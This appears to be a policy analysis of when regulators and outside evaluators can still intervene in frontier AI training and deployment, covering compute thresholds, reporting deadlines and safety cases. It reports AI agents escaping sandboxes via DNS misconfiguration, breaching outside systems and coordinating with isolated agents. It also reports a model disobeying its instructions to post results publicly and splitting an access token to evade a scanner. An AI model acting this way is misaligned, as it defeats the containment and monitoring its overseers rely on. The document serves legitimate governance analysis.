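# When regulators and third parties can still intervene in frontier AI development and deployment

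## What an intervention point is and what determines the time left to act

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train and test these models, use them internally and eventually offer them to the public. An intervention point is a moment when regulators, government testing institutes or independent evaluators can still change what happens next, even though they don't make the companies' decisions. The change may be modest, such as one more test or a tighter safeguard, or it may be a postponed release. The value of an intervention point depends on the time left to act, which is the number of days between an outsider learning of a problem and the step that can no longer be undone, minus the time it takes to assess the problem and respond.

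Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). California and New York both use a threshold of more than 10^26 FLOP.

### From training to release

In pre-training, the first stage, the company trains a neural network on a dataset close in size to the whole internet. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from over 30 countries.

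Post-training turns the pre-trained model into something useful. Engineers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall a standard view that pre-training took roughly 99 per cent of the compute; by mid-2025 industry observers put the share of post-training at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to grow. Much of the recent gain in capability comes from this later stage, so an outsider who examines a model straight after pre-training learns little about what the finished model will be able to do.

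Company staff, sometimes with outside help, should then test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as assisting with biological weapons or break-ins to computer systems. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Around the same time, employees start using the model for tasks such as writing code or running experiments, which is called internal deployment. The company may then release the model in stages, first to a small vetted group and later to wider ones, before releasing it to the general public. At release, the company publishes a transparency report on the model's capabilities, risks and tests, often called a system card or model card. Updates continue for as long as the model stays in use.

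In practice, the stages do not follow a strict order. Training runs routinely fail midway, and engineers restart them from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model. A company can also test or use one checkpoint while it trains the next. Capabilities can change without any new training, too. Reasoning models, for example, do better on many tasks when they get more computing time per question. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay by David Janků for the Centre for Future Generations, notes that developers give a model new abilities by adding tools and software around it, and that researchers have removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on a few hostile examples, for as little as 200 dollars. A test result therefore describes one version of a model in one setting, and it can be out of date before the release it was meant to inform.

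### Steps that no one can undo

A company that offers a model through its own servers can cut off a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. It loses those options when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring, and the company cannot recall the copies.

Theft has the same effect, but no one announces a date for it, so an outsider who watches only release dates will miss the risk. Janků's essay dwells on the case of a company that finds in its own tests that a model is dangerous and decides never to release it. An intruder could still steal the weights from the company's machines, or a careless employee could leak them. Janků cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA as a precedent.

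AI agents are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, and some of those steps touch systems that belong to other people. Bengio and colleagues note that this autonomy makes it harder for humans to intervene before a failure causes harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) records that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. The company can shut such an agent down within minutes of noticing, but this does not erase the data that the agent has already copied.

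The last of these steps is the use of a model to build its successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a case in which a model above the legal compute threshold helps its developer discover a better architecture. The developer then uses that architecture to train a new model with less compute, so the new model falls below the threshold. They ask whether the law should cover the second model because it descends from the first. Their concern is how to draft a statute, but the case also matters for timing, because withdrawing the first model achieves very little once the discovery exists. The step also has no obvious date, since a model's contribution to its successor may build up over hundreds of experiments.

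### What an outsider needs

To use an intervention point, an outsider needs information about the problem, either legal authority to act or access the company has agreed to, the skill to judge what the information means, and time to act before a step of the kind just described. Earlier work on controlling technology covers the first three. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, divides the second requirement into technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Time is a separate requirement for frontier models because a regulator may meet the other three and still act a week too late.

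Any of the four can be missing. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold information. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that governments are short of technical expertise. Even a skilled evaluator with good access could misjudge a model, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and could behave better when tested.

Several laws and institutions supply parts of what is needed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" or face civil penalties. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes largely similar duties, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses the corresponding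 term "serious incident". The European Commission's powers to enforce it start on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, BISI's briefing on the international review. Providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary EU Code of Practice of July 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. In these arrangements, the people best placed to judge a model have access because the company allows it. The state laws give officials a legal right to certain information but do not place them inside the company.

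### When a rule applies and when anyone checks

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes the stage of development a rule targets ("rule timing") from the stage at which somebody checks whether the company obeyed it ("scrutiny timing"), which debates about AI rules often conflate. The paper divides the life of an algorithm into an ex-ante stage before training, an ex-interim stage after training but before deployment, and an ex-post stage after deployment. A regulator can check a rule at the stage it targets or later, but not earlier, so only six of the nine pairings of rule and scrutiny timing are possible. For example, a ban on certain training data is an ex-ante rule. The regulator could verify compliance before granting a licence to train, in an assessment just before deployment, or only after somebody complains that the deployed system treats a minority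 group unfairly.

Ex-ante rules are rigid because the regulator writes them without having seen the model. Ex-post rules are blunt because outcomes depend on luck as well as on the company's conduct. Ex-interim rules rely on someone examining the model itself before it has hurt anyone. The drawback is that the examiner has to get access to a complex system, and perhaps to its training data, and understand it.

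Gillis and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a lender who chooses between a risky and a conservative policy for granting loans. After training, the lender has some indication of whether good or bad economic times lie ahead. If the regulator does nothing, the lender always picks the risky policy, and the regulator's expected payoff is 2 (in arbitrary units). If the regulator severely punishes every bad outcome, the lender picks the conservative policy even when good times are likely. The regulator's expected payoff is still 2, but the lender's expected profit drops from 4 to 2.5. A check between training and deployment raises the regulator's expected payoff to 2.75, minus the cost of the check. The regulator can also leave the lender alone at first and examine its original choice only if the risky policy has gone badly. This happens in a quarter of cases, so the expected payoff is 2.75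 minus a quarter of the cost.

On these numbers, the best regime targets the ex-interim stage and checks afterwards, as much of discrimination law does. But the saving depends on a bad outcome that society can absorb (a loss of 1 unit for the regulator) and a penalty large enough to deter. Gillis and colleagues conclude that the regulator should enforce the rule before deployment when there is little room for punishment afterwards. Frontier models fit that exception at the steps that matter most, because a fine cannot recover stolen weights and a company could not pay for the worst harms its model might help cause.

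Their scheme also fits internal deployment poorly. They concede that repeated testing and small in-house trials blur the line between ex-interim and ex-post. A lawyer might well classify a frontier model used only by its developer's engineers as pre-deployment, because it has no customers yet. But the model could already be acting as an agent on live systems and helping to train the next model.

### Early with little evidence, late with little influence

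The standard statement of the problem of when to control a technology is still Collingridge's, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it; once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, show that later writers often cite this passage but seldom engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time anyone could, whole economies had been organised around the car.

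Collingridge put little faith in better prediction. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and reverse it at small expense. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, pointed out that the ability to correct costs money, and that without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, nobody can decide how much to spend on it. Both points apply to the release of AI models. A staged release is easier to correct than the publication of weights, but it also reduces the company's sales and keeps useful tools from people who want them. Judging whether it is worth these losses requires a forecast of harm that is hard to obtain.

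Singer and colleagues call the AI version of this dilemma the "evidence dilemma", a term that Bengio and colleagues had used in February 2026. A government that responds too early risks entrenching ineffective policies, and one that delays may leave society open to serious harm. Collingridge emphasized that a technology can become too entrenched to change easily, while the evidence dilemma puts somewhat more emphasis on harm that may occur before the government acts. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to soften the dilemma. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get powers to verify the claims. This "trust but verify" approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It should give legislators better evidence for the next law,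 but it may not give anyone the means to hold back the model that the evidence came from.

Waiting to regulate until harms appear has worked before. Industrial democracies put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this pattern of regulation lagging and then catching up among the successes of the past decades. The article reports that coal-fired power caused an estimated 23,600 deaths in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls were tightened. Waiting also lets a society learn what it is regulating. LawAI warns that preventive rules require someone to predict the harms, and that they can easily be too broad for a technology with so many uses.

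Rules written early can also target the wrong thing. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, whose gains came from reinforcement learning and more thinking time when answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. A threshold based on the best understanding of early 2024 would have missed such models by the autumn.

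However, *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts catching up as a success only if nature undergoes no sudden collapse or irreversible change in the meantime. LawAI likewise finds prevention more valuable where harm is hard to reverse or where, as with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, it happens too fast for a later remedy to help. CFG goes furthest and wants rules before development begins, because tests before release miss dangers that emerge only in use and because a dangerous model is a liability from the day it exists. The weakness of this proposal is that lawmakers would have to define the forbidden systems in advance, which SB 1047's threshold did poorly.

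So each camp's argument is strongest for a different kind of harm. Waiting is sensible where damage builds slowly and the company can still change the product. It is a poor policy for a step that no one can reverse, because the evidence that would justify action may be the harm itself. The camps agree more about early information than about early restriction. Ball and Ramakrishnan, although they have doubts about compute thresholds, want a regime that lets the public and policymakers understand the risks before clearly dangerous properties appear. But early information helps only if it arrives with days to spare, and whether it will can be calculated.

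### Counting the days

The time left to act is a subtraction:

time left to act = (date of the irreversible step − date of the event) − detection delay − reporting delay − assessment time − response time

Detection is the company noticing the event, reporting is the outsider hearing of it, and assessment is working out what it means. Response covers whatever must happen to stop or change the irreversible step, such as a legal order or a negotiated delay. If these four stages together take longer than the time available before that step, the outsider is too late.

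Suppose a model does something dangerous during internal use on day 0, and the company plans to release it, including its weights, on day 20. The company notices the event on day 9. If the rule allows 15 days from discovery, as California's ordinarily does, the report may arrive as late as day 24, four days after the release. If the rule allows 72 hours, the report arrives by day 12, which leaves at least eight days before the release for assessment and response.

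| Company notices on | Deadline after discovery | Report arrives by | Days left before release on day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 9 | 15 days | Day 24 | None |
| Day 9 | 72 hours | Day 12 | 8 |
| Day 25 | 15 days | Day 40 | None |
| Day 25 | 72 hours | Day 28 | None |

Eight days is enough if officials need five to understand the event and two to secure a delay. If the assessment alone takes ten, the shorter deadline doesn't help them act before the release. No reporting deadline helps if the company notices the event only on day 25, because every reporting clock in the example starts at discovery. For a last-minute report to arrive by release day, the company would have to notice the event by day 5 under a 15-day deadline, or by day 17 under a 72-hour deadline.

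Legislators can shorten the reporting delay directly. The detection delay depends largely on how closely the company monitors its own systems, and the assessment delay depends largely on how many capable people the outsider employs. The company also sets the release date, so it can extend the time left to act by postponing the release, or reduce it by releasing sooner than planned, even if the regulator has acted promptly.

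When an agent acts on an outside system, the event and the irreversible step may fall on the same day. The first bracket is then zero, and the result is negative however quickly everyone works. Outsiders can only try to prevent the next occurrence, and the most useful warning for that is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses often fall outside mandatory reporting. An embedded evaluator might notice one on the day it happens. If the terms of access allow the evaluator to tell anyone, this would remove most of the detection and reporting delay.

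## Intervention before and during training

A company needs tens of thousands of chips for several months to train a frontier model, and it has to reserve them in advance. It therefore knows roughly how large the run will be before training begins. If the law requires the company to share that estimate, a regulator can learn about the model before it exists. At that stage, however, the regulator learns only the size of the run and has no model to test.

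### Estimating a run in advance

An engineer can estimate training compute from the design of the model. Training takes about six operations for each weight in the model and each token, or fragment of text, in the dataset. A plan to train 300 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore implies 6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The hardware gives a second estimate, which a regulator could use to check the first:

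compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. If the run achieved 35 per cent of that, it would have used 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, passed 10^25 FLOP on day 43 and finished at about 2.2 × 10^25.

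A larger run crosses the same threshold almost immediately. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and that Nvidia's H100 is about three times as good as the A100. Under the same assumption about achieved speed, 200,000 H100s would take about 177 days to complete the run.

| Run | FLOP per day | Passes 10^25 | Passes 10^26 |
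|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 A100s | 2.4 × 10^23 | Day 43 | Day 424, long after the run has ended |
| 200,000 H100s | 5.7 × 10^24 | Day 2 | Day 18 |

The dates depend on the assumed efficiency. At 25 per cent instead of 35, the GPT-4 run would have passed 10^25 FLOP on day 60. An estimate made before training can easily be off by that much, but it will seldom be so far off that a frontier run looks like an ordinary one.

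### What a notification does

A rule now in force under the EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of knowing that the model will meet it. The second condition can give the Commission notice before training is complete. According to a recital of the Act, providers can know by then whether a model will meet the threshold because training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of computing resources.

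The two weeks also run from when the company knows that the run will cross the threshold, so it should notify the Commission around the start of the run, with nearly six months of training still to come. If the two weeks ran only from the day of crossing, the Commission might not hear of the 200,000-chip run until day 16, two days before it passed 10^26 FLOP.

The provider can continue training after it sends the notice, without waiting for an answer. The Commission can add the model to a public list of models with systemic risk. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. Providers of listed models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, and impose fines. In principle, it could use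 the months of training to read the provider's plans and find people to test the finished model. But its power to restrict or withdraw a model concerns the European market, and a model still in training is not on any market.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the US federal government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The reports had to cover the training, the protection of the model weights and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter and including training runs planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal. California and New York use the same threshold, but neither state requires a company to give notice of a particular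 training run.

### Testing a model that is still in training

Once training has begun, the company can test a checkpoint. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically call for tests during training and before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards prove insufficient.

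OpenAI's first preparedness framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more operations. The company would fine-tune a copy of the model to bring out its dangerous abilities, then test versions with and without safeguards. Without fine-tuning, an unfinished model may fail a test simply because it doesn't follow instructions well.

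Tests scheduled at each doubling of training compute become less frequent as the run goes on. In the 200,000-chip example, with computing power and algorithms held constant, a company that tested at 10^25 FLOP and at every doubling afterwards would test four times in the first 15 days. Its last test before the end of the run would fall around day 113, leaving about 64 days of training without a test. To cover the final weeks, the company would have to add tests by date.

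The EU Code of Practice leaves more to the company. Signatories carry out lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" that they define in their own safety frameworks. These points can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power available for answering, or the tools the model can use. The Code sets no standard interval and doesn't require signatories to forward each result as it comes in. Their full report on the model is due before the model goes on the market. Checkpoint tests therefore give the company an opportunity to stop, but give the Commission one only if it asks for the results. A few outside assessors have had contractual access to some OpenAI checkpoints since November 2026.

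### Reinforcement learning and heavy inference

Training compute thresholds work less well now that much of the gain in capability comes after pre-training. According to Transformer, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, unlike every earlier GPT model.

Operations used for reinforcement learning count towards the European compute threshold. But a company that has already notified the Commission of a model does not have to do so again if it then puts the model through months of reinforcement learning. The model may learn to break out of its test environment in that time, and officials would not find out from the original notice.

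Inference, the computing a model does when it answers or acts, creates a wider gap. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews the EU threshold, the revoked American one and the emerging British approach, and finds that none of them covers inference. A model can gain ability at this stage by reasoning for longer, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that does more computing at inference. On these illustrative figures, the second model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU threshold. Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos on three other ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models and expanding a model that is already trained.

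One response is to regulate inference too. Ansari rates twenty ways of doing so, such as checks on who is buying computing power, and finds that the technology behind fifteen of them is already in commercial use. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari keeps the training threshold as a first filter, which seems right because it is easy to apply and still catches the largest runs early. But regulators can't use it to predict which of those runs will produce a dangerous model, or when.

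### Requiring permission before training

Requiring a licence, rather than only a notice, would let a regulator stop a company from proceeding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined a stricter version called approval regulation, in which the government grants a licence only after the company completes a required minimum of experiments.

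The model for a licence to train is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which controls medicines at two points. A company needs clearance to test a drug on people, and later needs approval to sell it. The FDA has 30 days to object to the first human trial, and if it doesn't, the company may proceed. A licence to train would resemble this earlier clearance, and the developer could not take the irreversible step until the regulator had had time to act.

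The main objection to licensing training runs is that nobody can say in advance what a model will be able to do. A drug company applies with results from laboratory and animal studies of the same molecule, whereas an AI company would have only a plan. The company can forecast fairly well how accurately the model will predict text, but not whether it will learn to find unknown flaws in software. Carpenter and Ezell likewise thought drug-style approval fit AI poorly, because the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. The objection is weaker if the licence depends on the company's precautions. Before the run starts, officials can inspect how the training cluster is isolated, how the weights are protected and how agents will be monitored, without knowing what the model will be able to do.

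If a review delayed training and left 200,000 chips idle, it would cost 9.6 million dollars a day, or 288 million over 30 days, at an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour. The actual cost would be lower, because companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. Losing a lead to competitors who did not have to wait would probably hurt a company more. Companies cannot easily prevent this by agreeing to wait together, because such an agreement may break antitrust law. A law requiring all of them to wait would remove that obstacle.

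A requirement to get permission before training would bind only companies within reach of the law, and a developer could train abroad. The EU addresses this by regulating whoever offers a model in Europe, wherever it was trained. This works for companies that want European customers. It does much less about a model that its developer keeps for internal use or that a thief copies, two of the cases in which requiring permission before training would be most valuable.

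None of the jurisdictions discussed here requires permission to train a model. California's proposals of November 2026 include testing during training. OpenAI has proposed a common rule for the industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time their systems reached an agreed capability threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one of the metrics. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a company would pass.

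### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, companies stopped training runs on their own initiative.

| Pause | What preceded it | What stopped | Length | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face intrusion and signs of dangerous cyber capability in a new model | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | 18 August |
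| Anthropic, August | Breaches of three organisations during misconfigured tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks | 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models | 11 days | By 25 September; restart announced on 23 October |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, early evidence indicated that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. Right after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped the research cluster jobs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with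 internet access, then reviewed them one at a time to decide which could resume.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was in addition to this. OpenAI used it to strengthen the isolation of its research systems and to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. The largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause, and *Path to Astra* later reported that the company restarted it on 28 August. Outsiders therefore had ten days' notice of that restart but no official role in it, and they learned of the two-week pause only after it had ended.

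Anthropic described its own pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The pause covered only the riskier training environments.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It exploited a faulty configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. OpenAI had spent much of the summer cutting its research systems off from the internet, and had described the new controls a month before the agent got around them.

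OpenAI then set teams of its own agents to break out of the restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause* quotes the company's admission that agents had escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They had also found ways to communicate with agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate from them. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, ending the September pause. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, but it did not rule out other routes.

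The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the repairs. By the time the restart became public, it was too late for outsiders to seek independent confirmation before training resumed.

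OpenAI itself can now act much faster than the statutory deadline of 15 days. Its August rules call for an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying behaviour. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot determine within another 30 minutes whether the alarm is false. IT之家 reports that a newer "Control Room" can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. However, the people who receive the alerts and give the command all work for OpenAI.

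### Whether anyone else could have ordered a pause

No regulator had an express power to order any of these pauses. SB 53 contains no procedure for suspending a training run, and New York's law was not yet in force. CAISI and UK AISI cannot give a developer orders. The European Commission had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, before all or most of these events. It could have requested information and pressed a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but its power under the Act to restrict or withdraw models applies to those on the market. It is untested whether the Commission could stop a run by demanding risk reduction, and the steps required before such a demand could hardly have been completed in 11 days.

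Courts are the other possibility. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, an article in AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a motion at the end of September for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had safeguards approved by a third party. Some commentators doubted that such an order would be compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies. In an emergency, a judge can act within days, which few regulators can do. But the judge has to be persuaded that the law allows it, and has no staff to examine a training cluster. Uthmeier filed the motion after OpenAI had already stopped training and only days before it started again.

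OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU AI Act, applies its risk assessments to models deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. An agent that escapes during a training run does not fit either category well. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed a broader approach than its existing safety framework and promised to extend its safeguards across training.

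### Safety cases before a run continues

OpenAI's proposal for training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, came on 28 September, during the second pause. In it, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be "required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI treats as a goal it has not yet reached.

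*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have long used them. Whoever writes a safety case makes a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For a training run, the main claim might be that the agents cannot harm anyone outside the company. A smaller claim would be that they cannot reach the internet, and the evidence might include the network design and the results of attempts to escape. A reviewer can then look for the weak point and challenge it. On 20 September the weak point was the filtering of DNS requests, and a reviewer who had demanded evidence for it might have found the fault before the agent did.

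*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed applying this to AI before the incidents. It argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's guidelines are narrower because they cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's internal or external deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

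A safety case of this kind would have to address three safeguards:

- Alignment training: the company checks its training tasks and graders so that they do not reward cheating. It tracks whether the model recognises tests, and sets limits beyond which the run may not continue. Automated graders do not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earns points for how its reasoning looks may learn to disguise it.
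- Containment: the company uses checkpoints from the run itself to attack the isolated environment and every service that the model could touch, such as a stored copy of web pages.
- Monitoring: a live system detects misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically. The company keeps records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

The guidelines also recommend written dissents, a way to return to an earlier checkpoint, and incident investigations followed by public disclosure. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the company wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers, so that it can remove the effects. If this worked, using a model to build its successor, one of the hardest steps to reverse, would become somewhat easier to reverse. Tracing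 would not help with design ideas that engineers had already learned from the model.

The senior managers reviewing the run would be the research lead or vice-president responsible, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto it. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Mowshowitz welcomed the vetoes but wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have them too, so that the decision would not rest with one level of management. He also wanted an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He doubted that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

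OpenAI would submit its safety case to its own executives, whereas in older industries such as British offshore oil, a government regulator must accept the operator's safety case before an installation can operate. OpenAI's executives have strong reasons to avoid another public escape, but they also have a competitive reason to resume training. Who accepts the safety case matters most for judgements like the one on 1 October, when the company had just learned that its agents could escape and had to decide whether the repairs were good enough.

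OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, whose first studies are meant to complement the safety cases. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine whether training has rewarded models for subverting their safeguards. Its team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. The published terms do not give the team a veto over a training run.

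## Intervention while a model is used only inside the company

Employees can start using a model as soon as one of its checkpoints is useful, often long before customers can. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that rules on frontier AI focus mainly on systems released to external users. By the time a company releases a model, it may have been using it for months, including to help build the model's successor.

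### Why release is a late trigger

The internal version of a model often has fewer safeguards and wider access than the version the public gets later. Companies train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but their researchers may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. An internal model may also be able to read private code, change experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions, so the model could cause harm if that employee is malicious or writes the instructions badly.

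Companies use these models to speed up their own research. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude". They also cite Sam Altman's goals for OpenAI to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. A rule that takes effect when a model is released does not cover this work, and it may encourage companies to keep their most capable systems internal, where they face less scrutiny.

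Outsiders can seldom tell how long a model is used only internally. Under SB 53, a transparency report must give a model's release date but not the date of its first internal use, and New York's list of required contents is the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives enough information to work out a minimum for one model. In it, OpenAI recalled announcing about two months earlier that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and described access to the model as still limited and internal. The gap between first use and any release was therefore at least about two months, and probably longer, because the model had to be working before it could produce the result.

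### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

OpenAI designed this model to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block external access, and then posted its method. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company quickly closed the post, other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's model Opus 4.7.

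In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran an evaluation. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a control that approves or blocks single actions would miss the plan.

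After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the employee running it decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. An outside reviewer might have disagreed in some cases. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which failed only because it timed out.

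The pause worked as an internal safeguard, since OpenAI noticed a problem its tests had missed and acted on it. But OpenAI restored limited access "several weeks" before 20 July, so the pause was over before the public heard of it. Nobody outside the company could ask for a longer pause or for a test of the new monitor before the model was used again, and OpenAI's account mentions no outside body that reviewed the decision.

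### Whether the law covers internal use

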